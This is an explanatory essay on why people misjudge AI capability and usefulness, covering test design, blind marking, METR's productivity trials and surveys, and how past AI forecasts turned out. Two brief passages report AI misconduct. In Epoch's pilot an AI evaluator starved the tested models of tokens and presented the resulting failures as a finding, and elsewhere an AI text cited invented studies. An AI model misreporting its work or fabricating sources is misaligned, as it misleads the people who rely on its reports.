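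Comparing two models is harder still. If one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 80%, and each gets ten tries, the worse model will tie or win about 38% of the time.

These calculations are optimistic when the tries are repeats of one prompt, because failures cluster. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 on 21 tasks in Rails, a toolkit for building websites, running each task three times. The model passed 58 of the 63 runs and 20 of the 21 tasks at least once, so three of the five failures must have come from the one task it never passed. If failures were independent, the chance of any task failing all three times would have been only about 1%. You therefore learn a lot about one prompt by running it ten times, but little about other prompts. Running ten different prompts once each is a better use of the same effort.

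### Marking the answers

In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked about 130 people to rate the logic of two texts on the same topic, one by an AI and one by a person. Nobody told them which was which, but at least 90% guessed correctly. On average they preferred the human text, though the difference was clearly significant only among those who had received no instruction in logical reasoning beforehand.

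The reasons people gave were one-sided. Among the 80 who had received instruction, 60% of those who preferred the AI text said nothing good about the human text, and 82% of those who preferred the human text said nothing bad about that text. Some readers praised the AI text for citing studies, but the AI had invented them.

Cun and colleagues conclude that people's existing views of AI's reasoning influence their ratings. That is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. An honest judge will also list more strengths for the text they think is better. People also gave their opinion of AI writing in the same session as their ratings, so a poor text may have lowered their opinion rather than the reverse. The experiment used only one pair of texts, and the AI text may have been worse. A stronger design would show everyone the same text and tell a random half that an AI wrote it.

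The invented studies are the more useful warning for anyone grading a chatbot's work, because they show that a reader can mistake a fault for a strength and reward it. The Center for AI Safety describes a similar case in which GPT-5.5 produced a fake 3D image, and a judge could catch it only by opening the project file and inspecting the geometry.

A tester's standards can also drift between trials. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes judging eight entries to an AI safety contest, seven of them in one long evening. A script written to check for consistency showed that Schipper's standard had dropped by three-quarters of a level along the way. Someone who tries two models a few hours apart may likewise judge them by different standards.

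Having another AI grade the work does not remove the problem. The Center for AI Safety warns that an AI judge has the same limitations as the AI workers it grades, so a judge that cannot reliably use 3D software will not open the file. It also cites OpenAI's finding that an automated grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks.

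### Guessing how the model will do elsewhere

After seeing a few of a model's answers, people predict how well it will answer questions they have not asked. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalization function. They write it as b(x | x′, f), the probability a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to another question, x′.

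These guesses matter because people give a model the work they expect it to do well. Its accuracy in use is therefore

Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

added up over all questions x. Here t is 1 if the model's answer f(x) is right and 0 if it is wrong, and h(x | f) is the share of the person's questions that are x. A benchmark replaces h(x | f) with a fixed share that is the same for every model, so it leaves out the effect of people's expectations.

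Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user who tries both correctly concludes that the first is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly assumes that the second is good at all mathematics.

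If the user has ten questions of each kind, the first model gets only the ten arithmetic questions and answers them all correctly. The second gets all thirty and answers twenty correctly, so its accuracy is only 67%, even though it can do everything the first can and more. Compared with the first model, the second gives the user ten more right answers and ten more wrong ones, so it is the worse choice only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

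To measure how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues asked survey participants how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one didn't change anyone's estimate for the other, so the researchers concentrated on pairs where it was likely to.

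They then trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when people would change their estimates. Given one pair of questions that had changed beliefs and another that had not, it correctly identified which was which 81% of the time. The model predicted that people were more likely to revise their view after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). This may be rational, since a failure is more informative when people expect success.

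People's guesses about what a model could do were sometimes badly wrong. When people saw Meta's Llama-2 70B correctly work out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps, they expected it to solve a very similar problem, but it got that one wrong.

Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well their answers matched these expectations, giving wrong answers more weight when mistakes mattered more. For a user willing to rely on a model whenever it seemed more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a user who needed to be 99% sure, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392.

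Summaries often make this 2024 result sound more striking than its details justify. The gap at the 99% level is tiny and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and GPT-4 still led at the 90% level. The expectations were BERT's predictions, and nobody in the study chose work for GPT-4. All eight models are also far less capable than those of 2026. The experiment makes it plausible that a more capable model can lead people to rely on it too much where mistakes are serious, but it cannot show whether current models do.

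*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examines how expectations of an AI move between kinds of task. In the study, 240 people used a simulated assistant to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The assistant gave scripted answers, which fixed its accuracy on each task. People whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher.

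At that rate, someone who finishes the grammar task thinking the assistant is right 90% of the time, instead of 60%, starts planning a trip with 9 to 12 points more confidence in it. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a failure to reset, but a complete reset would be too strict a standard, because good grammar is some evidence of a well-made system. How much it should count depends on how closely skill at grammar and skill at trip planning usually go together.

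The slow correction afterwards is harder to defend. Within each task, people updated their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as fast as Bayes' rule requires. Their beliefs about the assistant's accuracy were also the biggest factor in whether they accepted its answers, so a mistaken first impression would affect what they used it for.

A person's impression of one system can also affect how they judge others. Biswas and colleagues cite an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which one badly performing algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. A bad experience with an employer's outdated chatbot could lower someone's opinion of models they have never tried.

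### What Epoch AI found by testing its own work

Epoch AI has tried to avoid some of these problems by giving models its own staff's work and marking the results by hand. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch marked each result against the requirements it would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average.

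Careful marking caught mistakes that a quick reading could easily have missed. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing such a small token budget that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

Partial credit can hide how rarely a model gets everything right, so a score of 65% does not mean AI can do 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues say every one of these results would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. If a task has ten independent requirements and a model meets each one 90% of the time, it will meet all ten only about 35% of the time. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test on which Claude Fable 5 had the highest rubric score but met every requirement on just 3% of tasks.

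In November, Epoch tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, which had just set a record score of 174 on Epoch's benchmark index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Yet Hong reports that none of the six models met the staff standard.

A record benchmark score therefore doesn't guarantee work that a particular employer would accept. But a few tasks from one employer are a weak basis for ranking models. With only 11 tasks, as in October, a 50-point swing on one of them would move a model's average by nearly five points. A model's rank can also vary by field. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, though they thought it was bad at software engineering.

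The finding that no model met the staff standard could also be misleading. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers drop tasks once AI can do them, the remaining tasks will always make AI look unready, however much of the job it has taken over.

### A small, fair test

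Ho's trial in February was much smaller than these and closer to what an individual could do. It used three real tasks, allowed 30 to 60 minutes for each, and set a clear standard, which was whether Ho would use the result in practice. Its main weaknesses were that Ho deliberately chose tasks that were hard for AI and was the only judge.

The procedure below keeps the strengths of that trial and deals with most of the errors described above. The example is a letting agent who wants to know whether a model can answer tenants' emails.

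1. Write down the task, the standard and a guess before starting. The agent might write, "A reply passes if I would send it unchanged. I expect 70% to pass." List any error that means an automatic fail, such as a wrong date or an invented rule.
2. Draw the tasks at random. Number the last 100 emails and let a random number generator pick 20. Remove personal details, but do not swap out the dull emails or the awkward ones.
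3. Choose the system that matches the question. To learn what AI can do, use the strongest model available at a high effort setting. To learn what the office's free chatbot can do, use that. Record the model, the date and the settings, and supply the background that a new colleague would get.
4. Decide how many attempts and how much help to allow. The simplest rule is one attempt per email, in a fresh conversation, with no hints. Count every result. Rerun four or five emails to see how much the answers vary, but leave those reruns out of the total.
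5. Mark the replies without knowing who wrote them. Put the model's replies and the ones the office really sent into the same format, shuffle them, and ask a colleague to mark them. Since people often recognise AI writing, specific requirements are safer than a general impression. Check the facts, and slip a few early replies back in at the end to see whether the standard has drifted.
6. Report a range. If 16 of the 20 replies pass, the success rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 58% to 92%. Compare it with the human replies. If only 15 of those pass, 80% no longer looks like a failure.
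7. Limit the conclusion to what the test covered, which here is one model's replies to one office's emails. Legal letters need their own test, and so does the question of whether the model saves time, because people judge their own speed poorly. Keep the 20 emails and run them again when a major new model comes out.

If marking twenty tasks would take too long, ten are still enough to detect a large difference. A model that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 99% chance of passing at least seven out of ten, compared with about 1% for a model that succeeds 30% of the time.

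## Judging how much AI helps you

A fair test can show how often a model succeeds at a task, but not how much it helps the person using it. Most people judge that by feel. They finish a report with a chatbot's help, think it went quickly, and conclude that AI saves them a lot of time.

But someone who writes a report in three hours with AI has to guess how long it would have taken without it, and a small error in that guess becomes a large error in the estimated time saved. If they guess four hours, AI seems to have saved 25% of the time. If the true figure was three and a quarter hours, AI saved only about 8%, and if it was two and three-quarters, AI made them 15 minutes slower.

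Using AI can also mislead people about how much it helps. Reading a draft is usually less tiring than writing one, so the time spent may feel shorter than it was. AI also changes which tasks people take on. Someone who uses it to make a chart in ten minutes, instead of three hours by hand, has saved nearly three hours only if they would have made the chart anyway.

### METR's 2025 trial

Researchers can get the missing comparison by having people do many tasks and choosing at random which ones they may use AI for. For METR's first trial of this kind, Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 experienced programmers (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Each worked on a large open-source project, whose code anyone can read, and they had contributed to their projects for an average of five years.

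The programmers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each one. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and could use AI on 136 of them. For AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

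Becker and colleagues defined the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative number means that tasks took less time with AI. They also asked outside experts to predict the result.

| Source of estimate | Effect on time | Time for a job that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, predicting | −39% | 61 minutes |
| 54 machine learning experts, predicting | −38% | 62 minutes |
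| The programmers, before each task | −24% | 76 minutes |
| The programmers, after the trial | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

The programmers were slower with AI, and even after the trial they thought they had been faster. Yet they were reasonably good at forecasting how long tasks would take. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they used AI. The main result came from times they reported themselves, so they had recorded most of the evidence against their own impression. But they recorded each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they couldn't see the slowdown in any single entry.

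Becker and colleagues looked for causes in surveys, interviews and screen recordings. The programmers knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Some said working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. The programmers may therefore have mistaken ease for speed. However, another programmer noticed no difference in effort, and the researchers listed ease among the factors whose role was unclear.

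Inexperience with the tools is a less convincing explanation for the slowdown than it first appeared. At first, only one programmer was known to have used Cursor for more than 50 hours, and that person was faster with AI. After publication, a second programmer reported over 100 hours of experience, and that person had been slower. Including both cut the apparent gain among experienced users from about 25% to roughly zero.

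The 19% slowdown is out of date, and quoting it as a measure of current AI is hype against AI. Most of the tasks date from February and March 2025, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time that the result did not show that AI slowed down most programmers, or that later models would slow down the ones in the study.

People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes an earlier trial in which programmers wrote a simple web server as quickly as possible, some of them with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), those with Copilot were 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%.

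### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, and by February it no longer trusted the design. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that a growing number of programmers did not want to take part because they would have to do some of their work without AI.

The second trial covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had also been in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, making them about 1.22 times as fast (1 divided by 0.82). METR (2026) reports this as "a speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means less time, as in the formula above, not a slowdown. The 95% confidence interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new programmers, the estimate is 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both estimates favour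 AI, but both intervals include no effect.

The true benefit was probably larger. Some programmers stayed away, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose ten tasks take equally long without AI, and AI cuts the time by 5% for eight of them and by 80% for the other two. AI saves 20% overall, but if the programmer holds back those two tasks, the measured saving will be only 5%.

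This reasoning assumes that people can tell which tasks AI helps with most, which the first trial gives some reason to doubt. But an outside analysis suggests that their expectations were at least partly right by late 2025. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. METR calls its result a likely lower bound, and very weak evidence about how much the benefit had grown since early 2025. A pay cut to $50 an hour probably also discouraged some people from taking part, and those who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took.

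METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compared the two models on a single task, so it cannot show how much either helped compared with working without AI.

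### Speed and value

The question "How much does AI help you?" has several correct answers, even for someone who knows exactly how long every task would take without AI. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day, half on documents and half on code changes. Without AI, a document takes one hour and a code change takes five, so the engineer averages four documents and 0.8 code changes a day. With AI, a code change takes one hour, so the engineer produces four of each.

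The engineer could now do the old day's work in 4.8 hours instead of eight, which is 1.67 times as fast. The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, so the engineer does those tasks three times as fast. The increase in value is between these figures. If value is the square root of documents multiplied by code changes, it rises from about 1.79 to 4, or 2.24 times.

An engineer who makes four code changes in a day with AI might truthfully say that they would have taken three times as long by hand. That overstates the gain, because without AI the engineer would never have tried to make all four. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. For example, an academic might spend a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI speeds up nothing else, by this measure the academic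 is working 3.9 times as fast (0.9 + 0.1 × 30), although the website may be worth very little.

METR's ordering, which puts value between the two measures of speed, holds only if people choose the tasks that produce the most value and know how much AI helps with each. Someone who spends the afternoon on a task because AI makes it fun, or because they wrongly think AI makes it quick, could produce less value than before.

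Counting what people produce does not avoid the problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used a standard economic model to estimate the effect on research output. If coding took up half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, output would be multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, partly because AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most. The true figure could be lower if AI writes longer code for the same job, or higher if AI also helps with other parts of research. In a March survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that their output had increased fourfold.

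When AI saves one person time, it can also create work for someone else. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI tools raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to the software the firms produced. Programmers may have been right to feel faster, but after firms adopted AI agents, colleagues took longer to review code and sent more of it back for changes.

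### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the medians for three differently worded questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times. On one of those questions, respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

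METR's reasoning about Cadillac tasks predicts the gap between speed and value, but the survey has no measurements to check the answers against. METR took a closer look at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Because METR checked only the highest claims this way, it was much more likely to find overstatement than understatement.

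METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of AI's value of any group. They know the results of the 2025 trial well, so they may have corrected for a real tendency to overestimate, and METR leans weakly towards this explanation. But they may have corrected too much. The trial tested the tools of early 2025, so it gives them a reason to distrust their impressions but doesn't measure how wrong those impressions are a year later. Their work may also differ from other people's, or give them less freedom to switch to the tasks where AI is most valuable.

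Sampling could also explain some of the gap. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, while the response rate among its staff and their contacts was far higher. If enthusiasts were more likely to reply, the other groups' averages would be higher than the true averages for their professions, even if every answer was accurate. To separate these explanations, METR would need to time its staff and other workers on similar tasks with and without AI. Until then, the staff's low answers give other people reason to be a little more cautious about their own, but they do not establish the true figure.

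A standard discount won't reliably correct what people report, because some overestimate how much AI helps them and others underestimate it. The programmers in the 2025 trial thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, when it had made them 0.84 times as fast, so their estimate was too high by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the survey's threefold speed gain by 1.5 would give a factor of two. But the Copilot users' estimate was too low, so the same correction would have made it worse.

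Reviews find that people report larger gains from AI than researchers measure. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports a gap of roughly 70 percentage points between the highest claims, which come from self-reports and vendors, and the lowest, which come from independent measurements. However, METR points out that most of the experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys came later, when AI could do much more. Some of the gap may therefore reflect real improvement in AI rather than exaggeration.

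Changes in self-reports over time are also hard to interpret. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that in surveys by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. The models improved greatly over that period, so the drop is poor evidence that they became less capable. METR's respondents thought their benefit had grown, but they estimated the 2025 figure from memory.

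### Scoring higher and overestimating the score

People can misjudge both how fast they worked with AI and how well they did. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) had 246 Americans answer 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test with help from ChatGPT (using GPT-4o, a 2024 model). On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. An earlier sample of 3,543 people averaged 9.5 on the same questions without AI.

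The researchers then repeated the study with 452 people, some of whom worked without AI, and offered a small bonus for accurate estimates.

| Group in the second study | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

Aalto University, which led the research, announced it under the title *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. The table does not support that headline, because people without AI overestimated their scores by just as much. In the first study, however, the researchers found a stronger bias among AI users than in the earlier sample, so the evidence is mixed.

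The errors also partly cancel out in estimates of how much AI helped. In the second study, AI users scored 3.6 points higher than the other group, and their score estimates were 3.5 points higher. People in the first study estimated they would have scored 11.6 without AI, which implies a gain of 4.9 points. The comparison with the earlier sample suggests a gain of about 3.5, so they overstated the benefit, but by less than they overstated their scores.

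Their estimates of the model itself were further off. After watching ChatGPT answer 20 questions, people in the first study thought it would have got nearly 18 right on its own, though some impossible answers above 20 inflated that average. In 100 runs, it averaged 13.65, slightly better than the people using it. Many had pasted in each question and accepted the reply, and participants were on average nearly as confident in their wrong answers (77 out of 100) as in their right ones (82).

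Knowing more about AI did not seem to help. In both studies, people who reported a better technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more. The correlation was about 0.2, so reported understanding accounted for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Fernandes and colleagues also relied on people's ratings of their own knowledge. People who overrate their understanding of AI may also overrate their test scores, which would produce this correlation even if real expertise had no effect.

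### From helpfulness to capability

How much AI helps a person depends on what that person could do without it, so it is a poor guide to what AI can do. Suppose a job takes someone t minutes by hand. Asking a model to do it and checking the result takes c minutes, the model succeeds with probability p, and after a failure the person does the job by hand. The average time with AI is

c + (1 − p)t

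which is shorter than t only if pt is greater than c.

Suppose a model succeeds at a job 70% of the time, and prompting it and checking its work takes 15 minutes. An expert who could do the job in 20 minutes will take 21 minutes on average with AI, because they have to do the job themselves when the model fails. A newcomer who would need two hours will take 51 minutes on average, if they can check the result as quickly as the expert. Both should give the same estimate of the model's capability, although using it slows the expert down and makes the newcomer more than twice as fast.

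The slowdown METR measured in its 2025 study was compatible with fairly capable AI. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a code change correctly on some of the same projects, but left out required tests or documentation. AI can also save time even when it usually fails. If a job takes an hour by hand, and prompting the model and checking its work take two minutes, a model that succeeds only 20% of the time still cuts the average to 50 minutes.

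Anyone who wants to know how much time AI saves them can run a small version of METR's trial. They would list their tasks, estimate how long each will take, and then toss a coin for each one to decide whether to use AI. They would record all the time spent, including checking and later corrections. A small trial is likely to detect only a large effect, though. If the times vary as much as they did in METR's first trial, 20 tasks split evenly could show no average difference even if AI was cutting the time by about 40% or adding about 70%. They would need about 240 tasks, roughly as many as METR used, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% saving.

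## How AI forecasts have moved and how they turned out

People who distrust their own impressions of AI can consult forecasters, but forecasters have erred in both directions. All predictions that human-level AI would arrive by 2012 were too early. In 2022, researchers and skilled forecasters expected much less progress than occurred over the next three years. Forecasts for 2025 were fairly close on test scores but far too low on revenue.

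### Early dates for human-level AI

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 machines would pass his test of human-like conversation about 30% of the time. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, reduced 95 predictions made since then to a single date each for human-level AI. The experts' dates often differed by fifty years. But 34 of the 95 predictions put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, which is soon enough to make the predictor's work sound important but too far off for anyone to check the prediction during the predictor's career.

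Armstrong and Sotala also tested a theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

The most damaging conclusion in Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the column they had used to identify experts recorded how each person had reached their prediction. Ray Kurzweil and several others were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title and pointed out that Grace could find the mistake only because the data were public. The groups were small, but they differed once Armstrong sorted the predictions again. Of the predictions by AGI researchers,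 54% fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers and 13% of those by people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists.

Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed, all by expecting AI too soon. That is the only way a prediction can fail before AI arrives, because nobody can show until then that a forecast of 2090 is too late. Lists of failed AI timelines therefore make forecasters look more over-optimistic than they are.

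Armstrong and Sotala also doubted that anyone could forecast breakthroughs that depend on insight. They gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, noting that mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will solve a major problem. Fourteen years later, Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof.

### What AI researchers expected in 2016 and 2022

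Forecasts of smaller milestones are easier to grade because they can prove too early or too late within a few years. In 2016 Grace asked 352 AI researchers about 32 such milestones. About seven years later, the writer Scott Alexander checked their answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* and counted six milestones they had expected too early and six too late. The researchers had correctly predicted that AI would write a good high school history essay in 2023. They had also expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020, which it had not done.

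Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with mostly new respondents, and their forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than the researchers' median date, eight of them outside the 90% confidence intervals, and none came later. Some had happened before the survey began. An AI had beaten leading poker professionals in 2019, yet the median answer for that milestone was 2027. ChatGPT met five more milestones about three months after the survey closed, although the researchers had put them between four and ten years away.

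Alexander suspects that many researchers chose a number of years that sounded right for a task of that difficulty. If everyone always answers "about six years," the people asked six years before the event will seem to have predicted it well. The data partly fit this idea. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical milestone date moved three years later. It would have moved six years later if researchers had given the same number of years both times.

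The 2016 panel's record also looks less balanced now than when Alexander graded it. The panel expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, and the 2022 panel expected this in 2037, but AI had done it by 2026. Alexander could not yet count a distant date like 2066 as an error, so his early grading missed some of the researchers' pessimism.

### The persuasion tournament

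From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it, the tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Few participants changed their minds during the months of debate.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

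| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four questions were not independent. Anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to miss on all of them, so the table may show one large mistake rather than four. If the questions had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would turn out this way, and the experts' figures a chance of about 1 in 500.

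The same people expected too much from green technology, so their mistake did not come from general pessimism about technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50.

Superforecasters did worse than experts on these AI questions but about as well across all 38. Neither group's individual members beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have failed badly on the AI tests, where scores rose steeply. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule either.

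Other forecasters made the same kind of error at about the same time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest in which forecasters expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57.1%, but it reached 67.5%. Forecasts that extend a trend can also be too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fitted a trend to scores from many tests and found that forecasts made this way would have underestimated the most recent year of progress. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 made the underestimate larger.

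The tournament's results do not help much in deciding whose warnings about AI to believe, because participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. Someone who correctly expected high MMLU scores may or may not be right about extinction.

### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to forecast the following year. Epoch AI analysed the answers of the 421 participants. Most had some experience in AI, and half of all participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

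| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
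| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts for the five tests were good, with one clear miss on Cybench and smaller errors in both directions elsewhere. Some forecasters benefited from timing, because OpenAI announced o3 soon after the survey opened, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, and AI Digest later updated the starting figures it showed participants.

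These forecasters expected rapid AI progress, yet their revenue forecast was only about half the true figure. An outdated starting point caused part of the error. Epoch thinks the three companies' annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) was really about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. The median forecast assumed about 3.4-fold growth, which from $6.4 billion would have given nearly $22 billion and closed about 40% of the gap. The rest of the gap arose because revenue grew almost fivefold.

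But the forecasters overestimated how much public concern would grow, and it barely rose. People who follow AI closely may overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it.

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high, and it rose. According to Epoch, many forecasters correctly doubted that models would invent truly new threats, but did not expect them to give meaningful help to people with only basic training.

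People who expected human-level AI by 2030 made bolder forecasts for the tests than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Their disagreement about the long term may have little to do with next year's scores. Someone can expect rapid gains on every test and still think the tests measure only a small part of what people do at work.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is unusually easy to grade because it contains many specific predictions. In the story, AI takes over programming at a leading company and then becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people, during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group concluded that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's speed. At that rate, the story's final events would come in mid-2029.

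The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only 2.5 points by mid-2025, when the scenario had predicted a rise of 13. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the scenario's prediction. The length of programming task that models could complete 80% of the time grew 1.04 times as fast as the scenario's forecasting model predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as the published graph showed. That graph contained an error.

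The 65% figure depends on how the graders averaged their results. They averaged within categories first, because 7 of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power. Giving each prediction equal weight would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They also graded their own predictions, although they published them with the results in a spreadsheet that anyone can check.

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 70% to 90% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. Some of the increase from its earlier estimate may come from dropping older predictions, including those about test scores in mid-2025. The graders also found some clear misses. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that China would bring its AI companies together in a national project by mid-2026, but they saw no sign of this.

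The scenario was extremely fast, so progress at 65% or 80% of its pace does not mean progress was slow by ordinary standards. It used the timing its authors thought most likely, which was earlier than their median. The most likely year can come before the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, but spreads most of the rest over the following two decades, their median may fall in the 2030s.

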